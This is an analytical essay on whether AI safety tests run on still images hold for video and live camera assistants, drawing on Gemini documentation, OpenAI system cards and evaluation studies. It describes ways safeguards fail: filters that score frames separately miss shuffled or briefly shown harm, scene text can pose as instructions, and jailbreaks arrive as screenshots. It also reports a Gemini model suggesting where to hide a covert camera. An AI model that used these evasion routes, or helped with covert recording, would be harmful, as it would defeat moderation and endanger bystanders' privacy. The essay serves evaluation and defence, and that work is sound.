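# Extending image-based AI safety assessments to video and live camera input

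## How AI assistants went from single pictures to video and live cameras

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes pictures or video together with text and answers in text or speech. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both run on such models. ChatGPT users were first able to send a photograph and ask about it in September 2023. By December 2024, developers were giving Gemini hour-long videos in a single prompt, and ChatGPT subscribers could talk with the model about what their phone's camera was showing live.

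The first safety tests of these models used mostly still pictures. A tester showed the model one image, asked a question about it and judged the answer. How well the results apply to video depends partly on how video is processed before it reaches the model, which is fairly simple.

### How a model reads one picture

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. Google estimates that a token is about four characters long and that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The model takes in the tokens as one sequence and produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

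Typically, software divides a picture into small patches, and a part of the network called the image encoder turns them into image tokens, which are lists of numbers of the same kind that the model uses for text. These tokens join the same sequence as the user's question, so the model can connect the word "kettle" with the patches that show a kettle.

According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, an image of up to 384 pixels on each side counts as 258 tokens, and a larger one counts as 258 tokens for every tile of 768 by 768 pixels. A small picture therefore uses as many tokens as 150 to 200 words, but it can carry a good deal more information. In a test by the programmer Simon Willison, which Simons discusses on a web forum, Gemini listed the titles and authors of the books on a shelf from a 258-token image.

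### How video becomes pictures

Video needs one more step, frame sampling, which takes still pictures from the recording at set intervals. According to Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, Gemini by default samples one frame per second, processes the sound separately and adds a timestamp for every second. A cinema film runs at 24 frames per second, so the model receives only one frame in 24 and has to work out movement from the differences between stills. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. At this rate, an event that lasts a fifth of a second has a one in five chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

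How much video fits depends on the context window, the number of tokens that a model can take in at once. The window has to hold the user's question and any earlier conversation as well as the video. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so at one frame per second and 258 tokens per frame the pictures alone come to

3,600 × 258 = 928,800 tokens.

Gemini 1.0, the generation before Gemini 1.5, had a window of 32,000 tokens, enough for 124 frames, or about two minutes of video. The largest window any company then offered publicly was 200,000 tokens, according to Google (2024), enough for just under 13 minutes. Gemini 1.5 Pro arrived in February 2024 with an experimental window of one million tokens, which could hold an hour of frames with about 71,000 tokens to spare. In the launch announcement, *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis gave the example of a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film,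 which comes to 2,640 frames and about 681,000 tokens. When shown a simple line drawing, the model found the matching scene in the film.

A silent film suited the product because Google's tool for developers discarded the soundtrack at launch. Sound adds 32 tokens per second. With timestamps and other data, a second of video takes around 300 tokens. Anand's *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes Google's guidance that, at that rate, a million tokens hold slightly less than an hour.

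Google has since trained Gemini 2.5 to perform competitively with 66 tokens per frame instead of 258. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that a million-token window can now hold about three hours of video, up from one hour. It also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro could consistently recall a one-second event from a 46-minute video. At the default rate, that event would appear in one or at most two of the video's 2,760 frames.

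For the current Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, Google's *Media resolution* guide lists 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at the high setting, which Google recommends for reading small text. Sound uses 25 tokens per second. Google's *Video understanding* guide still gives 66, 258 and 32 for these figures, but the differences are too small to matter here. Leaving out timestamps and other data, the rates are as follows.

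| Setting | Tokens per frame | Tokens per second of sound | Tokens for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 at launch, no sound | 258 | 0 | 928,800 |
| The same frames with sound | 258 | 32 | 1,044,000 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 70 | 25 | 342,000 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, high setting | 280 | 25 | 1,098,000 |

A "million-token" window is in practice slightly larger than a million tokens. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, just enough for three hours of video at the default setting or about 57 minutes at the high setting.

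In 2024, Gemini used 258 tokens for either a small photograph or a video frame. Gemini 3 and 4 use about 1,120 tokens by default for a photograph and 70 for a video frame, so the same view gets about sixteen times as many tokens when it arrives as a photograph. Google considers 70 tokens enough for most scene description and action recognition. That may well be right, but a safety test on photographs no longer gives the model the same input as one on video frames, even when both show the same thing.

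Some models no longer take video frames only at fixed intervals. On 1 September 2026, TechDevNotes (2026) recorded a change in Google's developer guides, which now describe an "agentic" mode for video alongside the fixed one. In this mode, the model navigates the recording by itself. It might search the transcript for the right passage, load a few frames from that point to check a slide, and then answer. Google offers the mode on four of its smaller models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, and claims that it uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens on long videos. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports uses such as searching many hours of footage for one detail and going back over a chosen stretch at a higher frame rate. Because the frames the model sees in this mode depend on the question, answers to two questions about the same video can be based on quite different frames.

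### How a live camera differs from a recording

All of this concerns long-video input, where the user provides a recording of many minutes or hours all at once. Because the recorded events are already over, the model can have the last minute of the video in its context window before it answers the first question, and its answers cannot affect what the video shows.

Live camera input is a running feed that the model receives while it talks with the user. The Gemini Live API, which developers use to build live assistants with Google's models, takes a continuous stream of sound and one JPEG picture per second, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*. *Limits and specs*, from Google's app development platform Firebase, describes the input as a sequence of separate frames, recommends 768 by 768 pixels, and rules out uses such as commentary on fast sports. So a live feed, at least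 for Gemini, is also frame sampling, and it differs from recorded video in that the frames arrive during the conversation.

During a live session, an assistant can base its answer only on what it has received so far, and it has to answer quickly. Google Cloud advertises "immediate" spoken responses. Mintlify's developer guide, *Multimodal Live API*, puts the delay at under a second but provides no supporting measurements. Users can interrupt the model while it is speaking, and developers can set when it should speak and when it should stay silent.

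OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes two ways voice systems handle turn-taking. A turn-based model waits for the user to fall silent before it replies, and can mistake a pause or a passing noise for the end of a turn. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. With either design, a spoken warning can come too late, or the user can talk over it. Neither problem can occur with a written answer about a photograph.

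With a live camera, the model's advice can also change what the camera shows next. In December 2024 the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed ChatGPT's camera mode guiding students through equations on a chalkboard, one of two classroom examples in OpenAI's *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024). If the model suggests a wrong step and the student writes it down, the next frames show that step on the board, and the model bases its further advice on its own mistake. This does little harm in algebra, but the same thing can happen when someone is rewiring a socket, where the model may have only a few seconds to notice the mistake.

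### From GPT-4 with vision to camera glasses

OpenAI announced picture input for ChatGPT on 25 September 2023, using a version of GPT-4 called GPT-4 with vision. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) suggested household uses, such as photographing the fridge to plan dinner or the grill to find out why it won't start. Gemini 1.5 followed on 15 February 2024, at first for a limited group of developers and business customers.

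Live camera assistants came into public view in May 2024, when Google demonstrated a research prototype called Project Astra (unrelated to the GPT-6 Astra models that OpenAI released in 2026). That same month, OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o and talked about ChatGPT learning to watch a game and explain it, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real-time video analysis, rivaling Gemini 2*.

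ChatGPT users got the feature seven months later. OpenAI began to release camera sharing in Advanced Voice, its spoken mode, on 12 December 2024, one day after Google released a streaming demonstration of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was available to paying subscribers outside the European Union. In a blog note, *OpenAI*, Willison (2024) describes introducing a flock of chickens to ChatGPT by name and finding that it could tell them apart later in the same conversation. This can't be tested with a single photograph, because the model has to retain what it saw earlier. Google added camera sharing to Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its Gemini app, in 2025.

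By late 2026, the products had moved in different directions. OpenAI launched a full-duplex voice model, GPT-Live, on 8 July 2026 without support for video. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* still directs subscribers who want to share a camera or screen to the older Advanced mode, so ChatGPT users with the camera on talk to an earlier generation of voice system than those with it off. Google recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for new voice assistants, and Google Cloud lists smart glasses, robots and vehicles as places to put a live assistant. Meta has sold camera glasses with a built-in assistant under the Ray-Ban name since 2023. Glasses leave the user's hands free, but they also point a camera at bystanders, meaning anyone in view other than the user.

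### What a safety test on pictures measures

Developers publish their safety testing in a document that OpenAI calls a system card and Google calls a model card. It describes what a model does and how the developer tested it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists separate cards for Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 3.8 audio models, including the live model, so the tests for one product may be in more than one document.

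Part of this testing is red teaming, in which people try to find a model's faults, before or after release, by making it behave badly. Before ChatGPT accepted images, red teamers working with OpenAI looked for risks in areas such as extremism and scientific proficiency. Red teaming is good at finding faults that nobody had thought of, but less good at showing how common they are, because testers focus on areas where they expect problems.

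Researchers assess safety with a fixed set of test cases. In a single-image assessment, each case holds one still picture, usually with a text question, such as a photograph of a stranger with a request for the person's name. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model gives a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers in 30 of 200 cases has a rate of 15 percent, and a lower rate is safer. The rate depends on which pictures and questions are used and on how the judges distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so two rates are comparable only if these match.

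A developer who relies on such a score for a video product assumes carry-over, meaning that a safety result found with one type of input also holds for another. This assumption has some basis, since Gemini receives even a live feed as a series of still pictures. But it is unclear whether evidence from still pictures covers a model that takes in three hours of footage at once or talks to someone while the camera runs.

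## Reasons why a safety result for still images may or may not hold for video

### The case for carry-over

The best reason to expect a safety result for still images to hold for video is that the model receives video as pictures. A photograph of a kitchen knife and a video frame of the same knife typically go through the same image encoder, and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same for both. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, works by changing those weights, so its effects should be present whatever the user sends.

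A model can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, with little help from the picture. A harmful query states the harmful aim outright, while a benign query sounds harmless until it is read with the picture or video. Asking how to steal the car in the shot reveals the aim, and it matters little whether the car is moving. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both kinds of query with the same short videos, using 2,264 test cases in all. Qwen-VL-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 25.4 percent of the harmful queries and 78.3 percent of the benign ones. The researchers suggest that such models inherit their refusals from the underlying language model. If so, refusals triggered by wording should carry over quite well from photographs to video.

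The same result shows that the argument is weak when the query is benign, because the model has to understand the scene before it can refuse. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) builds such cases with a "text-only reader test", which requires that anyone who reads the question without the image find it innocent. One of its images shows a street with visible security cameras, where any harmful meaning has to come from the cameras rather than the words.

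A model can also pass a still-image safety test because it misunderstands the input. *MSTS* (2025), which used 400 prompts whose text and image are unsafe only in combination, found some models to be "safe by accident" because they failed to understand even simple prompts. Such a model might well fail on video, where several views of the same object could help it recognise what it is shown.

It is reasonable to assume that a safety result for still images also holds for video when the query is harmful, but this is doubtful when the query is benign. Video and live cameras also differ from photographs in five ways that could affect whether the result holds. We can reason about which failures these differences might cause, but finding out how common those failures are takes experiments, such as comparing the same request with an image and with a video.

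### Meaning spread over several frames

A video can be harmful even if each part is harmless by itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, define this kind of video as one in which the harm appears only when two or more parts are combined. They checked their clips with 20 volunteers, with one group watching whole videos and another watching the separate pieces in shuffled order. Among harmful videos whose harm lay in a sequence of scenes, the first group judged 96 percent to be harmful and the second group 2.5 percent. A test that showed one scene at a time would have missed nearly all of these videos.

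Models did badly even with the whole video. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9 percent of these clips unaided and 44.3 percent with a written list of harm categories, and no model reached 45 percent. Going from 8 frames to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points in the three models tested this way. The models apparently had the frames they needed but failed to connect them. This weakness is not permanent, since further training on such clips raised detection by more than 60 points in the strongest models.

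Wang and colleagues asked the models to judge videos, which is a different task from answering a user's question about one. Still, a model that fails to detect that a clip is harmful is probably less likely to refuse a question about it.

Sometimes the order of the frames carries the meaning. A clip of someone putting pills into a bottle, played backwards, shows someone taking them out. Many safety filters give each frame a score for harmfulness and block the video if the highest score passes a threshold. For frames with scores s₁ to sₙ, the decision depends only on

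max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Some video filters score each frame separately and judge a clip by its highest frame score. Shuffling the frames does not change that score, so Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that such a filter must give a harmful clip and its harmless shuffled version the same verdict, whatever the threshold. They studied services that generate video, where these filters check the finished clip. When they asked 110 people to judge clips that had passed such a filter, the participants blocked 70.6 percent of the clips in their original order and 16.0 percent of the shuffled versions.

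The proof applies to filters, but not to a model such as Gemini, which receives frames in order with timestamps. Gemini can use the order, but a test on single photographs doesn't measure how well it does so.

### Facts about a person that add up over time

Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a law article classifying privacy harms, calls gathering scattered facts about a person "aggregation." Each fact reveals little, but together they can reveal more than the person ever expected anyone to know. An hour of video from inside a house might show a school uniform, a box of medicine, an addressed envelope and when everyone leaves. A safety test that asks for the name of a stranger in one photograph doesn't measure this risk.

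Tests on sets of photographs can partly measure how much more a model infers about a person as it sees more images. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected ten photographs from each of 251 people and had models infer 12 traits, including age, income and health. In a trial with photographs of 50 volunteers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average accuracy rose from 62.2 percent with five pictures per person to 79.7 percent with ten, but only to 80.1 percent with eleven. The participants had picked photographs that hinted at their traits, so ten random frames from a phone camera would probably reveal less.

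It is less clear how much video adds beyond still images. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared full video with single frames on 508 everyday videos. One model correctly guessed the age group of the video's maker 54.3 percent of the time from full video and 46.9 percent from single frames. For education and location, single frames did slightly better, perhaps because one readable sign can show where someone lives.

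Shuffling the frames cut the model's accuracy on marital status from 72.0 to 61.1 percent, which might mean the model was using the order of events. But in the main test the same model declined to guess marital status for about nine videos in ten, so the comparison is probably based on only a few dozen answers. The evidence for accumulation across frames is fairly good, but there is little evidence that frame order matters for it.

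### Advice that changes what happens next

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety for Whom?* that assistants in smart glasses guide the user's next action, which may affect other people too. The next frames show the result of that action, as with the wrong step on the chalkboard.

A live session can also be safer than a photograph test would suggest, because a model that sees a wire in the wrong terminal has a chance to correct its own advice. A single-image assessment scores only one answer, so it doesn't measure whether a model corrects its mistakes or persists in them. Since its cases usually include a question, it also rarely tests whether the model will warn a user who hasn't asked anything. User studies have found several kinds of guidance errors, but one can see how much session length matters even without those studies.

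Suppose that a model fails on 1 percent of exchanges and that a session has 60 exchanges. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45.

If a session has 60 exchanges and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failure, about 45 percent of sessions contain at least one failure. If failures always occur together, only 1 percent of sessions contain any, but every answer in those sessions is bad. Both cases average 0.6 failures per session, and a test that scores exchanges one at a time would report the same 1 percent failure rate for each.

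Assuming that failures are independent ignores the causes they share. A dim cellar or an unusual boiler makes every exchange in a session harder. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures are systematic, unlike the random breakdowns of hardware parts, because they have a cause and recur until someone changes the design. Assuming that failures always coincide ignores changes within a session, such as better light, an easier step or a correction by the user. Both calculations also assume that the failure rate stays at 1 percent throughout. A test that starts every case in a fresh conversation can't show whether the rate is still 1 percent after 40 minutes.

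Real failures probably fall somewhere between being independent and always coinciding. In work by Cao, Guo and colleagues on video generators, a harmful clip got past the filter on 12.5 percent of tries. With four tries per request, at least one harmful clip got through for 32.7 percent of requests. That figure would be 41 percent if failures were independent and 12.5 percent if they always coincided. Four tries at one request differ from a conversation, but the results show that neither assumption is safe.

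### People and writing in the camera's view

People usually look at a photograph before uploading it, and they can crop it. A live camera captures whoever walks past, and these bystanders may not know that a model is processing the video or what the user is asking about them.

Han and colleagues tested ten models with 2,902 harmful requests, each paired with a first-person video clip, and sorted the requests by who would be harmed. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave unsafe answers slightly less often when requests targeted a person in view (42.2 percent) than when they would harm the user (50.1 percent). In one example about secretly recording another person, a Gemini model recognised the harm to privacy when the researchers asked about it, yet still suggested places to hide the camera. The clips lasted only 3 to 10 seconds, so the study does not measure how models behave over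 a live session.

Text in the scene, such as on a poster or someone else's screen, enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's question, and the model has to distinguish it from an instruction. The model may also repeat false text as advice. For example, it may repeat a notice on a workshop machine that wrongly states that the safety guard can be removed, even if the user never read the notice. The text can also be private, such as a neighbour's hospital letter on the table.

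FigStep, an older image test, already checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when they arrive as pictures. It prints the requests on plain white pictures, and Liu, Li and colleagues compare their videos with it. It does not check whether a model follows instructions that a third party has left in the room.

### Filters that check only some frames

A product may also have a separate safety filter in front of the model. To save computing time, the filter may check a fixed number of frames however long the video is. With 64 frames spread evenly over an hour, the gap between frames is

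3,600 ÷ 64 = 56.25 seconds.

A three-second event at a random moment has a probability of 3 ÷ 56.25, or about 5 percent, of falling on a sampled frame. In a one-minute clip, the same filter would sample about one frame per second and could not miss such an event. A developer who tested the filter only on short clips would therefore find no fault, although the filter would miss about 95 percent of three-second events in an hour of video.

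This problem affects video models as well as filters. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* that many of these models read a fixed number of frames. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video leave gaps of about eight seconds, and the gaps grow with the length of the video.

The 5 percent figure assumes that the event happens once, at a time unrelated to the sampling. If it happened ten times at unrelated moments, the filter would sample it at least once 42 percent of the time. The timing may not be random if someone has edited the video to evade the filter. The figure also doesn't account for the chance that the filter samples the right frame but misjudges it.

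The filter and the model may also receive different frames. At Gemini's default of one frame per second, the model receives about three frames of a three-second event, while a 64-frame filter would probably receive none. This can't happen with a single photograph, because both receive the same picture.

Checking more frames catches only some of the harmful videos that a filter misses. Cao, Guo and colleagues took the harmful clips that had passed a filter which checked 8 of 97 frames, and scored all 97. About a third contained an unsafe frame that the filter had skipped. The others passed on every frame and were harmful only when seen in motion.

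### Stating the conditions of a safety claim

Engineers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since a car that drives safely on a motorway may not be safe in a city. They deal with it by writing down an operational design domain, the conditions under which a safety claim is meant to hold. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites an international standard for this, ISO 34503.

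Khlaaf proposes the same approach for general AI models that handle several types of input. These models have too many uses for anyone to assess their safety in general, so developers should assess each intended use separately. The description of each use should include the people involved, including those the system observes, and the sensors and interfaces it uses.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that safety cases include "validity boundaries", the conditions under which the argument no longer holds.

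A claim for still images might read as follows, with invented figures:

> When an adult starts a conversation by uploading one photograph and typing one question about it in English, version 3 of the model, used through the chat app with its standard filters, gives a harmful answer in no more than 2 percent of cases. This claim covers only the kinds of harm in the test set. It no longer applies if the developer changes the model, the filters or the number of tokens per picture.

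For a live camera that helps people cook, almost every part of the claim has to change.

| Part of the claim | Still images | Live camera |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, chat app and filters | Also the camera, the voice system and the rules for when the model speaks |
| Input | One photograph | One frame per second, with sound, for up to 20 minutes |
| Scene | A picture the user has chosen | Home kitchens in normal light, with bystanders and writing in view |
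| Request | One typed question | Spoken questions, interruptions and periods without any question |
| Failure | A harmful answer | Also late advice, a missing warning or private facts about a bystander |
| Limit | 2 percent of answers | 1 percent of sessions |
| Claim lapses | New model, filters or picture settings | Also a new frame rate, a new type of camera or longer sessions |

The limit for a live camera counts sessions because the failure rate per answer doesn't determine how many users will encounter a failure. A per-session limit also takes much longer to test. To be 95 percent confident that no more than 2 percent of answers are harmful, a tester needs about 150 cases without a failure, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that no more than 1 percent of sessions contain a failure, the tester needs about 300 sessions without one. At 20 minutes per session,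 that is 100 hours of cooking.

### What a better image test could cover

Developers could test for some of these differences without video. They could show a model a sequence of stills to see whether it connects one scene with the next, then shuffle the stills to see whether it uses their order. The test would also need harmless sequences, or a model could score well by treating everything as suspicious. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) includes harmless controls in its test, which uses sets of images. Stills leave out sound, though. Wang and colleagues also made videos whose pictures and soundtrack were harmless separately. When the two played together, viewers judged 98 percent of the harmful combinations to be harmful.

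Sets of photographs of the same person can test for facts that accumulate across images, at least over a few dozen pictures. Unposed photographs taken with camera glasses would cover most cases involving bystanders or visible writing, but not a person who walks in halfway through a conversation or a notice that comes into view after the user has asked a question.

To test a filter that skips frames, a developer has to run full-length videos with brief events at known times through the finished product, because testing the model alone bypasses the filter. Testing how the model's advice and a person's actions affect each other requires a live session, or a simulation in which the next frame depends on the model's earlier output. A recording is not enough, because the person in it acts the same way regardless of the model's advice.

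## What OpenAI tested before ChatGPT could watch live video

Before camera sharing reached ChatGPT users in December 2024, OpenAI had published two relevant system cards. The first, from September 2023, covers GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V), and all its vision tests use still images. The second, from August 2024, covers GPT-4o, a model that takes in text, sound, images and video. Outside testers tried GPT-4o with video before the launch, but neither card includes a figure for how safely the model behaved with video. OpenAI chose what to report in the cards, so it may have run other tests.

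### Photographs and GPT-4V

Most of the safety figures in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) are refusal rates, the share of risky requests that the model declines. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in photographs, using pictures of celebrities and members of Congress from public collections and pictures of its own employees to represent less well-known people. The model refused more than 98 percent of these requests, and its accuracy at identifying people fell to 0 percent. It also refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice and every request for an "ungrounded inference", meaning a conclusion about someone that the picture can't support, such as which of two people is more dangerous.

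OpenAI was less strict about location. It measured how well GPT-4V could identify where a photograph was taken and found that the model could usually get no closer than the city. OpenAI judged that this limit reduced the risk of someone using the model to find a particular person. That judgment is reasonable for a single photograph but less convincing for a camera carried down a street, because every shop sign and bus stop narrows the area.

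For some tests, OpenAI took written prompts it had already used on GPT-4 and replaced up to two words in each with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". It also made screenshots of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In one screenshot test, GPT-4V and a separate refusal system together refused every harmful request. These tests check whether the model still recognises a harmful request when part of it is a picture. They give some reason to expect refusals on video when the user's aim is plain, but they don't cover scenes where the harm depends on what happens next.

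GPT-4V also refuses to say whether two photographs show the same person. This refusal matters more for video, because following someone through a video requires making that judgement repeatedly. OpenAI tested how well the model could match a person to a reference picture, but only with still images.

Red teamers also found that when they showed GPT-4V two state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. A model that reads video as a series of pictures might have the same bias, though one example isn't enough to tell how common it is.

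In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4V gave instructions for making a synthetic opioid, but they contained errors. It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structure, but correctly identified some poisonous mushrooms. Medically trained red teamers found that it could answer the same question about a scan correctly once and wrongly the next time. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical use.

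The closest thing to live guidance in the card is a trial with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and low-vision people. Nearly 200 testers, and later 16,000, took photographs with their phones and received descriptions from GPT-4V. One tester reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. A live camera makes some of these uses more tempting, especially crossing the street, but OpenAI published no error rates for them.

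For the most serious risks, OpenAI openly relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-4, which covered help with weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and risks such as self-replication. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment in those areas" because image input does not meaningfully change what the model can do there. The card contains no measurement to support this. OpenAI did measure ordinary refusals, and its internal tests found that GPT-4V refused harmful text as well as the underlying language model did.

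### Red teaming GPT-4o with a camera

GPT-4o handles all its types of input with a single neural network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, and gave them successive versions of the model to test in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Red teamers | Input | How they tested |
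|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Speech and text | Internal tool, single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Speech, images and text | Internal tool, single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Speech, images and text | Internal tool, longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Speech and video | iPhone app, longer conversations in real time |

The fourth phase was much closer to the eventual product than any test on photographs. The red teamers used near-final versions of the model in the app and could react to its answers as a user would. They might well have come across problems such as advice that came too late or a mistake that the model kept repeating.

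OpenAI asked the red teamers to focus on risks from audio input and generated speech. They also covered private information, location and identifying people, which all matter for a camera, but OpenAI does not report how much of this work involved video. Nor does it report how many video sessions there were, how long they lasted or how many went wrong. It takes roughly 300 sessions to test whether fewer than 1 percent go wrong, and the 65 red teamers could have run that many with five sessions each. The result would apply only to the kinds of session they tried, but it would have given readers a figure to judge.

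OpenAI used the red teamers' findings to design new measurements. The ones in the card are about voice, such as whether the model imitates the user's voice and whether it identifies a speaker. The card's list of remaining weaknesses is also mostly about voice. It includes anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. Camera input has similar problems, such as dim light, blurred movement and objects half out of view, but the card contains no findings on them.

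### How OpenAI measured carry-over to speech

OpenAI directly tested whether GPT-4o's safety behavior in text carried over to speech. It converted prompts from existing written safety tests to audio with Voice Engine, its speech generator, and played them to GPT-4o. It then transcribed the spoken answers and scored them with the classifier it used for written ones. Since the requests and the scoring stayed the same, any difference in the results should come mainly from the switch to speech.

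The difference between text and audio was small. The share of safe answers was 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse was 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) and the appendix of the PDF version instead give 0.99 and 1.0 for safe answers. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, but text and audio are within two percentage points of each other in both sets of figures.

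OpenAI also acknowledged several limits of this method. Voice Engine may misread a prompt, and equations and computer code don't convert well to speech. Generated speech may lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real use. A transcript of the answer also omits any problems with the sound itself. To test one of these concerns, OpenAI used 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no overall difference in safety behaviour. It had tested GPT-4o's medical knowledge with written questions, and noted that further work was needed to show whether those scores carried over to speech.

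Other results in the card show why a new type of input needs its own test. An early version of GPT-4o refused to identify people by voice in 83 percent of the cases where it should have, while GPT-4V had refused to identify people in photographs more than 98 percent of the time. After further training, the figure for voices rose to 98 percent. On questions about a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or accent, the model responded correctly 60 percent of the time at first and 84 percent at release. The early version may have had little safety training of any kind, so the change of input may not explain the whole gap between photographs and voices, but OpenAI found the problem because it tested voices separately.

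GPT-4o refused plainly harmful requests almost as reliably in speech as in text, but the early model did much worse on benign questions such as "who is this?" Users with a live camera are likely to ask many short questions like this.

OpenAI could have made a similar comparison for video without much difficulty by filming the objects in its test photographs, asking the same questions about the photographs and the clips, and comparing the refusal rates. The test would have had limits, since a staged clip of a knife on a table differs from an hour of live video from someone's kitchen, just as a generated voice differs from a conversation in a noisy car. But it would at least have shown whether switching from photographs to video made a difference by itself.

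The card also describes filters that check transcripts of what the user and the model say. These can catch a harmful spoken request or a harmful answer, but a transcript of the user's speech does not include what the camera shows. For GPT-4V, OpenAI had a tool that read the text in uploaded images and passed it to a moderation filter. OpenAI does not say in the GPT-4o card whether a similar tool checks live video.

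### Catastrophic risks

OpenAI assesses catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It tested whether GPT-4o could help with hacking or biological threats, persuade people, and act autonomously. It rated persuasion as medium risk and the others as low. OpenAI says these tests covered the model's text capabilities, with audio added for persuasion. In a footnote elsewhere in the system card, it describes most of them as covering "text and vision", so a few may have used images, but it reports no results specific to images or video.

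In the main biology test, experts and novices answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4o's help and some with only the internet. GPT-4o also scored 69 percent on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. A camera could matter most for troubleshooting, because a novice would no longer have to know which details to describe. It probably wouldn't have made GPT-4o dangerous, given the model's mistakes with chemistry and complex scientific figures, but OpenAI rated the risk low without testing camera-assisted troubleshooting.

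Persuasion was the only risk that OpenAI tested in both text and speech. It rated text slightly above the threshold for medium risk and voice as low risk, so applying the text rating to speech would have overstated the risk. The two studies measured different things, however, so the ratings don't show that the voice is less persuasive than the same words in writing.

### What "no incremental risks" covers

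The GPT-4o system card's only general conclusion about the model's vision is in a footnote. After evaluating text and vision, OpenAI reported that "no incremental risks were found beyond existing work" described in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards.

This may mean that "vision" includes video, and that the 65 red teamers in the fourth phase tried it and found nothing new. That is plausible, because the same network produces GPT-4o's refusals for both photographs and video, and if the model had started naming strangers as soon as it received video, somebody would probably have noticed. The red teamers would have been less likely to notice a failure that occurs in one session out of several hundred, or only after half an hour of filming.

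"Vision" most likely means only still images here, in which case the footnote is not a finding about video. The footnote is attached to a sentence about types of input that existed before speech, which OpenAI lists as text and image. OpenAI also says in the introduction that the card evaluates "text and image capabilities" alongside voice. The earlier work that OpenAI uses for comparison contains no video either.

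OpenAI paid for a round of testing with the camera on, so it did not rely only on tests with photographs. It may have kept detailed results, but the published evidence that GPT-4o was safe with video only describes who tested it and how, without giving results. Outside researchers have since measured GPT-4o's refusals on video.

### The launch of camera sharing

OpenAI presented camera and screen sharing in a live stream on 12 December 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finally launches screen and live video observation for paying ChatGPT users* (2024) reported. The red teaming described in the GPT-4o card had ended more than five months earlier. The card dates from August, so we can't learn from it whether OpenAI changed the model or repeated any of the tests before the live stream.

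OpenAI does not appear to have published a new card, or an addendum to the old one, for the launch. Willison complained the next day that the only announcement he could find to link to was a page of frequently asked questions. OpenAI promoted the feature in its education newsletter that week without mentioning safety tests or limits on use. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that outside red teamers had assessed "new modalities like voice and video generation". Video generation is a different product from live video input, so this is not evidence about whether they tested the camera feature.

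OpenAI released the feature in stages, starting with Team subscribers and most Plus and Pro subscribers. Enterprise and education customers had to wait until January, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported that Plus and Pro subscribers in Europe would get it later, as had happened with Advanced Voice. Neither report gives safety as the reason for the staged release. Releasing a product in stages can give a company time to notice problems before everyone has it, but a company may also do so because of limited server capacity or legal caution.

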